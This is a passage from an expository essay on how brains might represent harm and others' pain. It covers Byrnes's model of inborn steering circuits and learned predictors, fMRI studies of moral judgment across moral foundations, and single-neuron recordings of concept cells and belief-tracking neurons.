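The detectors explain why Maya reacts to a scream. To explain why she reacts to a text message, Byrnes proposes that the Learning Subsystem contains many small circuits, called short-term predictors or Thought Assessors, that each learn to predict one signal in the Steering Subsystem. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) had already proposed a related idea, that evolution equips the brain with many specialised measures of error to train different parts of the cortex.

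In the simplest version, a predictor's output is a weighted sum, $p = w \cdot c$, of the current pattern of activity $c$ in the cortex. The Steering Subsystem then supplies the actual value of the signal, $s$, and the weights change by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(s - p)\,c$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the signal was stronger than predicted, the weights of the active inputs go up. If it was weaker, they go down.

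Suppose $s$ is the sudden arousal that a scream triggers. Maya has heard screams at accidents and seen people clutch their hands, so her predictor has learned to put weight on the concept of injury. Tom's message activates that concept, and the predictor fires even though nobody has screamed. The prediction can then trigger the arousal by itself, and Maya's heart speeds up.

This is Byrnes's solution to the addressing problem. The predictor's output runs along a connection whose function is inborn, so the Steering Subsystem can respond to it in a fixed way. Learning selects the predictor's inputs from any cells in the cortex that are useful. Byrnes compares one type of predictor to the linear probes that researchers train on language models. The comparison suggests a shared weakness, because a predictor trained on screams will also put weight on anything that reliably accompanies them.

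Animals have learning circuits roughly like this. Marblestone notes that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to separate compartments of the fly's centre for associative learning. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons signal whether a note came closer to the song of an older tutor, so the training signal depends on a comparison with something the bird has learned. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals.

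A 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman shows how a crude cue could lead to a more abstract concept. The model has an inborn detector for one object setting another in motion, and it labels the likely cause as a hand. It then learns to tell where people are looking, on the assumption that eyes tend to follow hands. So the mechanism can work in principle, and other animals have similar ones, but these findings don't show that human predictors respond to a concept as abstract as injury. Byrnes expects to find most of these predictors in the amygdala, the lateral septum and part of the nucleus accumbens, but has not located them more precisely.

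### Whose pain?

For Maya to feel concern for Tom, her Steering Subsystem would need a signal that someone else feels bad, since she might get the same jolt of arousal from a horror film. Byrnes looks for the source of this signal in the overlap between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others. The thoughts "my stomach is getting punched" and "his stomach is getting punched" share some activity, so a predictor that has learned to expect a cringe from the first should also respond, though more weakly, to the second. Byrnes calls this fast, involuntary response a transient empathetic simulation, and it need not involve sympathy.

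Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises naturally from how brains learn to predict reward, so evolution did not have to add it separately. Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*, arguing that brains easily learn different feelings about things that resemble each other. For example, tofu looks a lot like feta, but someone can love one and dislike the other.

Simple arithmetic shows why this is a problem for empathy. Suppose a predictor of Maya's own pain has two inputs, the concept of pain and the concept of Tom. Her own injuries activate the inputs as (1, 0), and learning from them has given the predictor the weights (1, 0). If Tom hurts his hand and the inputs are (0.6, 1), the predictor's output is 0.6, but the correct value is 0 because Maya is not in pain. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights change to (0.82, −0.30), and seeing the same injury again would produce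 an output of only 0.19. After enough injuries to both of them, the weights would settle at (1, −0.6), and the predictor would respond fully to Maya's pain and not at all to Tom's.

In the May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes avoids this by having the Steering Subsystem control what Maya attends to and when her predictors learn. The mechanism has several parts:

- **Learning from one's own body.** Certain predictors learn only while Maya attends to her own bodily sensations. At those times her concept of pain is active when she is in pain, so they learn the right connection. At other times $\eta$ is zero. They still produce an output, but their weights stay at (1, 0) however often Tom gets hurt.
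- **The social attention reflex.** When Maya's brainstem detects Tom's face or voice, it directs her attention to him and, for a fraction of a second, away from her own bodily sensations. Her concepts of bodily feelings no longer have to match the state of her own body. They settle into whatever best fits the rest of her thoughts, which are about Tom, and so the concept of pain becomes active.
- **A gate.** The predictor now responds to the concept of pain, and its output passes through a connection that opens only during the reflex. A pain signal that arrives this way therefore indicates that someone else is in pain.

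The reflex has its own predictor, so the thought of Tom can trigger it when he is somewhere else. This is how the text message would have its effect. The resulting signal contains very little information. It can indicate that Tom seems to be in pain, but not what he sees or believes, because no inborn circuit could use that information.

Whether Maya minds depends on her relationship with him. Byrnes adds an inborn signal that ranges from enemy to friend, and a burst of arousal that reflects how much seems to be at stake. A simple way to write the proposal is

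$$r = a \times f \times p$$

Here $p$ is how pleasant the other person's feeling seems, $f$ is positive for friends and negative for enemies, $a$ is the arousal, and $r$ is how good or bad the thought feels to Maya. Tom is a friend in pain, so $f$ is positive, $p$ is negative, and the thought is unpleasant. If a rival had shut his fingers in the door, $f$ and $p$ would both be negative, and Maya would feel a little schadenfreude. Fetching ice for Tom appeals to her because she expects it to make him feel better. Walking away and thinking about something else would also end the unpleasant thought, and Byrnes acknowledges that people sometimes shut out suffering in this way.

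Byrnes describes these specific social circuits as speculative and oversimplified at best, though he is sure of the inborn detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident about the roles of attention and learning rate. He does not know where the reflex or the friend signal is located. The predictors for bodily feelings might be in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex (later experiments on pain in others concern part of the cingulate cortex), but he names several other candidates. He suggests looking for the reflex by finding the cells that detect faces, tracing their connections and testing each target in turn.

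Behavioural evidence supports the formula only loosely. In a 2014 study that Byrnes cites, rats freed other rats from restraints, but only those they felt friendly towards. The formula predicts this, but so do simpler explanations. As Byrnes points out, rats may make a particular squeak when they are happy, and other rats may find it rewarding to hear. If so, they would help without representing anyone's feelings.

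### Concern learned from other people

On a rival view, moral concern comes mostly from culture and language. Children are born disliking pain, liking comfort and perhaps interested in people. They then learn from caregivers, stories and rules that hurting others is wrong. In one version, children absorb kindness the same way they learn that hidden objects still exist, because everyone around them takes both for granted.

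There is a good argument that learning must supply most of what adults value. One participant in a discussion of *The heritability of human values* guessed that it would take thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe the inborn reward circuits, and millions or billions to describe everything an adult likes or wants. Humans have only about 25,000 genes. Byrnes can accept this argument, because the circuits he proposes are simple and learning determines what activates them. The disagreement is about whether one of the inborn signals specifically concerns other people's feelings, or whether general rewards such as comfort and praise are enough.

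Learning may affect even the bodily feelings that Byrnes uses as training signals. *Social regulation of allostasis* (Atzil and Barrett, 2017) discusses Fotopoulou and Tsakiris's proposal that affect and the sense of one's own body develop through relationships with other people. If so, a child's concept of pain partly reflects how caregivers responded to the child's pain. Culture can also influence something as basic as vision. In a 1966 comparison of 16 societies, American undergraduates judged the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion to be equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari did not experience the illusion. A reaction that seems automatic to one group may therefore be learned.

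People can learn to care about a particular person. USC Dornsife reports an experiment in which people came to care more about someone whose happiness was linked to their own reward, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. This fits the rival view well, but it also fits Byrnes's account, in which someone who makes good things happen comes to count as a friend.

Sociopaths who function well in society are a harder case for the rival view. They grow up with the same language and culture as everyone else, and according to Byrnes they understand the world and themselves but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. If hearing that cruelty is wrong were enough to produce concern for others, they should have it. A defender of the rival view could reply that sociopaths respond less to praise or punishment and so learn less from the same upbringing. Researchers would have to find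 out whether the deficit is specific to other people's feelings to decide between these explanations.

Evidence that values run in families wouldn't decide the matter either, even if shared upbringing could be ruled out. A gene that made children more eager for approval could affect their morals without influencing any circuit that responds to suffering. One of Turner's commenters suggested the stricter test of looking for a gene that changes how people think about one thing, such as seeking power, and has no other visible effect.

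### Where a harm circuit could be

If Turner is right, the genome doesn't specify which cells represent the concept of harm. Researchers would have to find the concept separately in each brain, as they do in each language model. Any similarity between brains would come from their similar layouts and similar learning.

Byrnes's account also predicts that the cortex learns a concept of harm, in a location the genome doesn't specify. The parts with predictable locations would be in the hypothalamus and brainstem, with predictors connecting them to the cortex. Those parts would respond to faces, screams and signs that someone feels bad, rather than to harm itself. A theft that Tom never notices causes him no distress, so it would affect Maya's circuit only if she imagined him finding out. The suffering of an enemy would produce the opposite reaction to the suffering of a friend. Someone with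 damage to these inborn parts should still be able to say what is harmful but should mind it less.

If concern for others comes mostly from culture, the brain would have a concept of harm in the cortex and a general reward system, but nothing connecting them that is specific to other people's feelings. Damage to the reward system should weaken other learned values along with concern for others. The activity patterns for harm should also differ more between people from different cultures than they would if Byrnes's account were right, at least in the circuits that make people care.

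A brain scan that finds a pattern for harm in the cortex would therefore fit all of these views, since adults could have learned the concept under any of them. Evidence for an inborn circuit would have to come from groups of cells too small for voxels to distinguish, and from experiments that change how much an animal responds to another's distress. A language model trained only to predict text has no counterpart to the Steering Subsystem's social drives. A harm direction in such a model would correspond to the learned concept in Maya's cortex, and finding it would not show that the model tends to avoid harm.

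## Brain scans of people judging harm

In most brain-scan experiments on harm, people lie in an fMRI scanner, read short stories about bad behaviour and press a button to rate it. The scans can show whether the brain registers the separate parts of a harmful act, such as the intention behind it and the suffering it causes. Finding a pattern for harm in the cortex could also help decide between dyadic morality and moral foundations theory, which differ on whether all wrongs share one pattern. It wouldn't show whether people are born with the concept of harm.

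### A cousin's peanut allergy

Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues (2013), in *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions*, asked whether a brain scan can distinguish deliberate harm from accidental harm. In one of their stories, you either "definitely knew" about your cousin's peanut allergy or "had no idea" of it. In the first experiment, 23 adults read 12 stories about intentional harm, 12 about accidental harm and 12 about neutral acts such as eating lunch. They rated how much blame each act deserved from 1 to 4.

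The researchers focused on regions involved in theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend. They located these regions in each person by comparing brain activity during stories about false beliefs with activity during stories about outdated photographs and maps. One is the right temporoparietal junction, at the side of the brain.

Their classifier compared correlations. They split each person's scans into two halves and averaged every voxel's response to each type of story. If a region distinguishes accidents from intentional harm, its pattern for accidents in one half should resemble its pattern for accidents in the other half more than its pattern for intentional harm. The measure is

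$$D = z(r_{\text{same}}) - z(r_{\text{different}})$$

where $r$ is the correlation between two patterns and $z$ is a standard transformation that makes correlations easier to test statistically. The method doesn't produce a percentage of correct guesses. Across three experiments with 53 people, the right temporoparietal junction averaged 0.96 for patterns of the same type and 0.81 for patterns of different types, which correspond to correlations of about 0.74 and 0.67. So the patterns for accidents and intentional harm were very similar, but the small difference between them was reliable (p = 0.0002). No other theory-of-mind region showed it.

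The second and third experiments used different stories and worded the clues to intention differently, so the classifier probably wasn't just detecting particular phrases. In the third, 14 students answered true-or-false questions and made no moral judgments, but their brain patterns for accidental and intentional harm still differed. In the first two, people whose patterns differed more also distinguished more between accidents and intentional harm when they assigned blame (r = 0.6).

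However, the pattern did not distinguish failed attempts to harm someone from neutral acts, so it is not a general signal of bad intentions. The finding also depended on knowing where to look. When Koster-Hale and colleagues searched the whole brain, the right temporoparietal junction did not stand out across all 53 participants, but it did among the half whose judgments depended most on intention.

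In a fourth experiment, 16 autistic adults read the stories from the first experiment. Their brain activity patterns differed between harmful and neutral acts, but no theory-of-mind region showed different patterns for accidents and intentional harm. Noisy scans probably don't explain this, because the patterns were at least as consistent between the two halves of the data as those of the non-autistic adults. The autistic participants still blamed intentional harm far more than accidents, though the gap was somewhat smaller than in the first group, so their brains must have registered the difference in some form that the scans missed. The group had an average IQ of 120, so the result may not apply to autistic people in general.

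### Disgusting acts with no victim

Participants in the first experiment also read 24 stories about disgusting but harmless acts, such as smearing feces on one's own face. Moral foundations theory classes these as violations of sanctity, or purity. Koster-Hale and colleagues left these stories out of their analysis, but a later analysis by the same research group found that the right temporoparietal junction responded more to harmful acts than to impure ones. Its pattern of activity differed between intentional and accidental acts only when the acts were harmful.

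Dungan and Young (2019) argue that brain scans from their laboratory are evidence against the idea that people notice the intention behind an impure act but disregard it because they want to condemn someone whose character repels them.

If dyadic morality is right that people judge every wrong by comparing it with an intentional agent who damages a victim, intention should matter for incest as well as for poisoning. The region's failure to distinguish intentional from accidental impure acts therefore fits moral foundations theory better. However, most of the impure acts in these stories have no victim, or at most a willing partner. The region might represent intentions whenever they affect someone else, whatever the act's moral category. Stories about impure acts done to an unwilling person would help separate these explanations.

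*Illuminating the conceptual structure of the space of moral violations* (Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues, 2017) mapped the two categories across the whole cortex. It used scans from 39 people, 14 of them autistic. The two earlier analyses had already used some of these scans. The 48 violations were 12 each of physical harm (such as poisoning), psychological harm (such as insults), contact with contaminants (such as drinking human blood) and incest. Another 12 stories were neutral.

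They used representational similarity analysis rather than training a classifier. They moved a small window through the cortex and, at each position, correlated the voxel patterns for every pair of the 60 stories (1,770 pairs). They then used a statistical model to test whether stories from the same category produced unusually similar patterns there.

Stories about harm, whether physical or psychological, evoked similar patterns of activity in the precuneus, a region on the inner surface of the brain towards the back. Stories about impurity evoked similar patterns in the left inferior frontal gyrus, but those about contamination and those about incest formed groups in different sets of regions. The precuneus result is good evidence of something like an abstract concept of harm, since poisoning and insults have little in common apart from hurting someone. However, *A functional neuroimaging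 investigation of Moral Foundations Theory* (Khoudary, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) reports that a 2018 study by Tsoi and colleagues found that patterns in the precuneus also distinguish physical from emotional harm.

It is less clear that the moral category itself produces these groups. Wasserman and colleagues asked other people to rate the acts on qualities such as disgustingness, weirdness and rationality. When an algorithm sorted the violations into two clusters using only these ratings, the clusters matched the division between harm and purity except for one of the 24 harm stories. A brain region that responds to disgust or weirdness could therefore appear to respond to moral categories.

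### Sugar or poison

A person can also judge an act by what happened to the victim. In *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, Patil, Calò and colleagues (2017) separated outcome from intention with stories in which someone puts white powder in another person's coffee. The person adding the powder believes it is either sugar or poison, and the belief may be right or wrong. Participants in Italy read 36 stories of this kind and rated how acceptable the behaviour was and how much blame the person deserved. The researchers obtained usable scans from 42 participants.

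To find regions that respond to other people's pain, Patil and colleagues showed the participants 18 short videos of people hearing painful sounds. The regions they examined included parts of the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. They then measured how active these regions became during the stories, without trying to decode a pattern.

The network helped encode harmful outcomes, and people with more activity in it judged more severely. When participants considered accidental harm, the network became less active while they judged acceptability but not while they judged blame. Patil and colleagues concluded that people blame someone for an accident partly because they feel for the victim. Their surveys provide modest support. People who scored higher on tests of empathy condemned accidents slightly more, with correlations between 0.13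 and 0.18. In another survey, asking people to share the victim's pain led them to recommend more punishment for accidents, but not to consider the acts more wrong.

This interpretation assumes that activity in the network indicates empathy, but Patil and colleagues acknowledge that other things activate it too. They located the network by comparing brain activity during the painful videos with activity at rest, so some of the regions may respond to any expressive face. The review *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* notes that the anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex often respond to signals of reward and punishment.

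A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that 30% of tasks involve empathy, and that the network is active in 80% of those tasks and in 40% of the others. If a scan shows activity, the probability that the task involves empathy is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7} \approx 0.46$$

The activity raises the probability that the task involves empathy from 30% to 46%, which is still less than half. Neuroscientists use the term "reverse inference" for inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region. It is reliable only when few other processes activate the region.

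### A pattern for each foundation

Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023) tested moral foundations theory more directly in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*. They scanned 64 people who rated descriptions of acts that violated one of the foundations. For comparison, the participants also rated breaches of social convention, such as drinking coffee with a spoon.

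All the moral violations activated a shared network more than the breaches of convention did. The network included the medial prefrontal cortex, the temporoparietal junction and the posterior cingulate cortex, and it overlapped heavily with the regions people use for theory of mind. People also took longer to rate moral violations, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain*, so some of the extra activity may reflect longer thought rather than anything moral.

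The researchers then used a linear classifier to tell which kind of violation a person was judging. They trained it on the brain maps of all participants but one and tested it on the person left out, as shown in a figure reproduced in *Moral reasoning found to display characteristic patterns in the brain* (Tasoff, 2023). With eight conditions, guessing would be right about one time in eight. The classifier could reliably identify the category, using patterns spread across the cortex.

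The classifier worked even on people whose scans it wasn't trained on, so moral categories must produce similar patterns in different brains, at least at the scale of voxels. Brains with similar layouts can also learn similar things, so this doesn't refute Turner's argument about the genome.

Hopp and his co-authors argued that such decoding would be impossible if the brain treated all moral categories as one. Hopp noted that faces and houses activate the same visual region but produce different patterns there. But a dyadic theorist could reply that the brain uses one process to judge the harm in both beatings and betrayals, just as it uses one visual system to process both faces and houses. Hopp told UC Santa Barbara that a unified and a divided account of morality could be compatible.

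Khoudary and colleagues scanned 27 people at Duke University who rated 120 short descriptions, 15 for each of eight categories. They analyzed the scans with partial least squares, which finds brain-wide patterns that vary with the task and are uncorrelated with one another, rather than differences between particular pairs of categories. The researchers decided beforehand what each result would mean. One pattern per foundation would strongly support the theory's modular structure. Patterns that grouped the foundations in ways the theory doesn't predict would show that morality has several parts, but would be only weak evidence that the parts are the foundations.

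Khoudary and colleagues found two patterns, which separated purity, loyalty, physical harm and fairness from the rest. Emotional harm did not separate in the same way as physical harm, although moral foundations theory assigns both to the care/harm foundation. The researchers called the results partial evidence for modules in the brain. They also pointed out that a negative result wouldn't have counted against the theory, which describes parts of the mind and doesn't require them to have separate signatures in the brain.

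All these participants rated isolated sentences. For *Four-dimensional neural space for moral inference*, Chen, Santavirta and colleagues instead scanned 96 people watching a 70-minute film about the Finnish Civil War, without asking them to judge anything. Another 43 people rated short clips of the film on 20 qualities, including harm, betrayal, pleasure and arousal. The researchers grouped these qualities into four categories (virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion) and looked for brain activity that rose and fell with each category. Each category had a different pattern of activity, but all four activated the temporoparietal junction and the inferior parietal lobe.

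The grouping came from the ratings, not the scans, and shows which qualities occur together in one war film. It seems to contradict moral foundations theory because it puts harm with betrayal, cheating, oppression and degradation, but the same group also includes displeasure and arousal. As with the red apples that are usually ripe, brain activity that follows the group may be responding to harm or to any of the other qualities.

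### One scale of wrongness

If judgments of all kinds of wrongs share something in the brain, a pattern of activity that tracks how wrong people judge one kind to be should also track this for the others. Hopp, Youk and colleagues tested this in a preprint, *A sensitive and specific neural signature robustly predicts graded computations*, with 151 people in four samples. The 64 people in the training sample appear to be those from the 2023 study, and the 27 at Duke appear to be those whom Khoudary and colleagues scanned, so the three studies are not independent.

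The signature works like a linear probe, with one weight per voxel. The researchers trained the weights to predict how wrong people would rate an act on a scale from 1 to 4. They also used the signature's scores to guess which of two scans from the same person went with the higher rating. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Sample | People | Correlation with ratings | Ratings of 1 and 4 told apart | Ratings of 1 and 2 told apart |
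|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Barbara, training | 64 | 0.78 | 98% | 91% |
| Santa Barbara, new | 30 | 0.60 | 90% | 59% |
| Duke | 27 | 0.49 | 93% | 74% |
| Amsterdam | 30 | 0.42 | 100% | 80% |

The signature separates the extremes very well, even in people scanned on a different machine in another country. It is less reliable when the differences are small, and the 59% result is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

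It also depends on many regions. As an act seemed more wrong, activity rose in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate cortex, the left temporoparietal junction and several deeper structures. It fell in some other regions, including the right posterior insula, part of the network that Patil and colleagues linked to empathy. So a region that helps people register a victim's pain doesn't necessarily become more active as an act seems more wrong.

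The researchers also trained separate models on single categories and tested them on the others, which is close to training a classifier on beatings and testing it on betrayals. The next table compares the model trained only on physical harm with a common model of wrongness. Each number is the average within-person correlation between the model's predictions and the ratings.

| Stories tested | Model trained on physical harm | Common model |
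|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Emotional harm | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Liberty | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Loyalty | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Authority | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Sanctity | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Social norms | −0.05 | 0.20 |

The physical-harm model did better on unfairness and impurity than on physical harm. This would be very surprising if the brain encoded each foundation entirely separately. The model did worse on betrayals, but still better than the model trained on betrayals, which scored only 0.18 on them. So the brain's response to different wrongs has a substantial shared component, as dyadic morality predicts.

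That component may not be perceived harm, though. The participants rated how wrong each act was, not how much harm they saw in it, so the signature may reflect wrongness, seriousness or anything else that rises with the ratings. A signal for perceived harm should do best on stories about physical harm, but the signature's scores followed people's average ratings of those stories only in the training sample (r = 0.62). In the other three samples, the correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.25. For stories about sanctity, the scores followed the ratings in all four samples. No sample had more than about 15 stories about physical harm, so a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected.

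Unpleasantness is a less likely explanation. Hopp and colleagues compared their signature with an older one that other researchers had trained to detect negative emotion in people looking at pictures. The older signature correlated much more weakly with the wrongness ratings (0.16 to 0.46). The wrongness signature barely correlated with negative emotion (0.04) or disgust (0.03). However, it was trained on written stories, and the tests of emotion and disgust used pictures, so the change of format may partly explain these low correlations.

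So far, the scans suggest that different categories of wrongdoing produce a shared brain response, along with some responses that differ between categories. Neither theory predicted exactly this pattern, but both are compatible with it.

### Morality as a kind of vehicle

Most of these studies find activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction. Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts*, combined earlier imaging studies and found that both regions are active whether people face moral dilemmas or judge straightforward wrongs. People also use both regions to think about other minds when nothing moral is at stake, so this activity is weak evidence for a moral centre in the brain. In the film study, regions that responded to more social features also responded to more moral ones.

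Some researchers who have reviewed the evidence now conclude that none of the brain systems involved in moral judgment appears to be specifically moral, although neuroscientists once hoped to find a dedicated moral organ. They compare morality to the category of vehicles, which groups bicycles, sailing boats and nuclear submarines by what people use them for, even though they work in different ways. Similarly, moral judgment draws on systems that assign value, represent other minds and apply rules, all of which have other uses. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* also holds that a general system encodes both moral and non-moral values, with help from regions that represent other people's intentions and emotions.

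*Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* reports an experiment in which people alternated between moral and perceptual choices about the same stimuli. Difficult choices of the two kinds produced distinct patterns of brain activity. In some areas, including the temporoparietal junction, the signal changed in opposite directions as the choices became harder. This difference seems to suggest specifically moral processing, but a system for representing other minds could also produce it, since moral choices usually require thinking about people and perceptual ones usually don't.

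This makes it less likely that the brain has a single harm detector. Its response to a poisoning would instead combine assessments of the poisoner's intention, the victim's suffering and how bad the outcome is, each made by a system that also has other functions. The similar patterns in the precuneus might reflect this combination, or only a component that the harm stories share.

### What a voxel averages away

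The voxels in Koster-Hale's experiments measured 3 by 3 by 4 millimetres. According to the researchers, a distinction can appear in such data only if the neurons encode it and neurons with similar preferences are at least partly clustered together.

In a simplified example, a voxel has 1,000 neurons that each fire 10 times a second for their preferred type of harm and 5 times for the other. If 500 prefer accidents and 500 prefer intentional harm, the voxel's total is 7,500 firings a second for both types, even though every neuron distinguishes them. If 520 prefer intentional harm, the totals become 7,600 for intentional harm and 7,400 for accidents, and a sensitive scan might detect the difference. Multivoxel pattern analysis depends on small imbalances of this kind. Perhaps the autistic participants' neurons distinguished accidents from intentional harm but were more evenly mixed, in which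 case the scans would have missed the distinction.

A classifier can also succeed by using information that plays no part in moral judgment. When 30 people looked at morally charged pictures, a classifier could distinguish every pair of ten moral categories using only activity in the occipital lobe, which mainly processes vision. Pictures of violence look different from pictures of people caring for each other. The problem seems smaller for written stories. When Hopp and colleagues retrained the wrongness signature without the occipital lobe, its correlation with the ratings in the training sample fell only from 0.78 to 0.71. Other regions could still be responding to what a story is about, such as blood or families, instead of to its moral category.

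Even a pattern that follows perceived harm perfectly might have no influence on the judgment. The patterns in Koster-Hale's participants correlated with how they assigned blame, which suggests that the brain uses the information about intention, but a third factor, such as how closely people read the stories, could produce the same correlation. Experiments that interfere with the right temporoparietal junction provide stronger evidence, because people rely less on intentions in their moral judgments afterward.

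## Single neurons, and experiments that switch brain regions off

Fine electrodes pick up the pulses of individual neurons, so they can detect distinctions that a brain scan misses. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and some of these patients agree to look at pictures or listen to stories while researchers record the neurons' activity. In animals, researchers can also silence or destroy a brain region to test whether a behaviour depends on it.

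To represent that someone harmed Tom, a brain has to represent Tom, often what the person who harmed him believed, and usually what Tom felt. Researchers have found cells that respond to particular individuals, to others' beliefs, and to others' feelings, though in separate experiments and not all in the same species.

### Seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston

The best examples of a localised code in the human brain come from the medial temporal lobe, which lies deep in the side of the brain and includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from this region in eight patients. The researchers showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, and noted which pictures made any cell respond. In a later session they showed several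 views of the people and things in those pictures.

One cell in a patient's hippocampus fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and was nearly silent for most of the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman and her printed name, but not to pictures of Catwoman that didn't show her. At a third electrode, activity rose for the Sydney Opera House and for the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house, so the activity followed what the patient thought the picture showed.

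Researchers call these concept cells, and they are a small minority. Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded 993 units (a unit is one neuron, or a few that the electrode can't tell apart). Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different views of the same person or thing. Only eight also responded to the written name. *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009) added spoken names and found cells that responded to a person in all three forms. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes one of these cells, which fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for Whoopi Goldberg. More recently, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reported 314 units that each responded to exactly one picture,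 86 of which also responded to the matching written name.

The brain is unlikely to keep one cell, or one small set of cells, for each person and use it for nothing else. Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 people and things, and each unit responds to exactly one of them. Quian Quiroga and colleagues typically tested 47 units with 94 pictures in a session, so they should have found a responsive unit in about every other session (47 × 94 / 10,000 ≈ 0.44). They found about six per session. Choosing some pictures to suit the patient would raise the expected number, but probably not by that much. Most of these cells must respond to several things, and half an hour of testing reveals only one or two of them.

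When a cell responds to several things, they often have a personal or learned connection. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes a cell that responded to the actors Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both fought Rocky in the *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played him. Other cells started responding to a second person or place soon after the patient learned to associate it with the first. Arruda and Quian Quiroga also point out that neighbouring cells usually respond to unrelated things, so a voxel would average the signal away.

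Some researchers doubt that the cells respond to concepts. Cao (2025) contrasts the exemplar-based model, in which a few highly selective cells represent a person, with a feature-based model, in which many cells each respond to visual features that different faces share. A recent study found feature-based cells in the hippocampus and amygdala, and proposed that some supposed concept cells respond to people who merely look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that the study showed each picture only once, used a weak criterion for a response, and found responses too late (438 milliseconds after the picture appeared) to belong to visual perception. Quian Quiroga isn't a neutral judge, because he helped discover concept cells. Still, the shape of a face can't explain a cell's response to a printed name.

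Surgery on a patient known as H.M. suggests that people don't need concept cells in order to have concepts. Surgeons removed parts of his medial temporal lobe on both sides to treat epilepsy. He could no longer form new memories of events, but he did about as well as other people on tests of meaning and general knowledge. People lose concepts when a different region, the anterior temporal lobe, degenerates, and damage on its right side tends to affect social concepts. Arruda and Quian Quiroga propose that concept cells link the parts of a remembered event and point to details stored elsewhere. If someone found a cell in a patient's hippocampus that fired for every harmful act, as an engineer might hope, the cell might help the patient remember those acts without being what the patient uses to recognise them.

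### One person in two stories

A useful neural code for a person such as Tom should work whether he is at a party or in hospital. In rodents, cells in the hippocampus often change their responses when the surroundings or the task change. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human cells do the same. Nine patients learned short stories, usually two about each of two people. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu Falls at Christmas and runs into Jackie Chan.

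Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one of the two people or places, and only one of these responded differently to the two stories about its preferred subject. A decoder that used all the units in a session identified the person or place 84% of the time and the story 46% of the time, with chance at 50% for both. When the patients later retold the stories, the cells began firing before the patients said the name, and their firing again did not depend on the story.

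The brain must record the context somewhere, because the patients remembered which story was which. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) found neurons that encode context by using a task that depended on it. Sixteen patients saw a question such as "Bigger?" or "Older?", then two pictures, and chose the picture that best answered it. Of 3,109 neurons, 597 distinguished the pictures and 200 distinguished the questions. For example, one fired for a biscuit whatever the question was, and another fired for any picture, but only after "Older?". Only 50 responded to particular combinations, such as a train after "Brighter?". The separation wasn't complete, since 73 of the 597 picture neurons also fired more after some questions than others.

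With separate cells for pictures and questions, nine kinds of cell are enough to represent all 20 combinations of four pictures and five questions. If the brain treated harm as another context, cells for Tom and cells for harm could fire together when Tom gets hurt, and the brain wouldn't need a cell for "harm to Tom". Someone who knows 1,000 people and 50 kinds of harm would then need 1,050 kinds of cell instead of 50,000.

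Harm creates a difficulty that the biscuit doesn't. The cells for Tom, Maya and harm would all fire whether Tom hit Maya or Maya hit Tom, so something else has to record who did it. Bausch and colleagues found that after the task had paired pictures with questions, the firing of picture cells in one region predicted the firing of question cells in the hippocampus tens of milliseconds later. Such timing might link a person to a role, but the experiment involved no roles. It is also unclear whether the patients relied on this coordination to answer. According to University Hospital Bonn (2026), an important next step is to disrupt the interaction between the cells and see whether people still retrieve the right memory or make the right choice.

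### Where Tom thinks the jar is

An accident and an attempted poisoning can differ only in what someone believes. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021), in *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, looked for cells that track such beliefs. They recorded from 212 neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex of 11 patients. Scans had already linked this region, an upper inner part of the front of the brain, to theory of mind.

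The patients listened to very short stories and answered a question about each. In one, you and Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and you move the jar to a cupboard. The question is where Tom thinks the jar is. In the matching physical story, you photograph the jar before you move it, and the question is where the jar is in the photograph. Both stories involve outdated information about the jar's location, but only the first requires thinking about someone's mind.

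Forty-two neurons (20%) distinguished the questions about beliefs from the physical ones, and together they did so with 83% accuracy. Forty-nine (23%) distinguished true beliefs from false ones. Jamali and colleagues then checked what else those 49 might be responding to:

| Comparison | Accuracy of the cells that track others' beliefs |
|---|---|
| Tom's belief is true or false | 78% |
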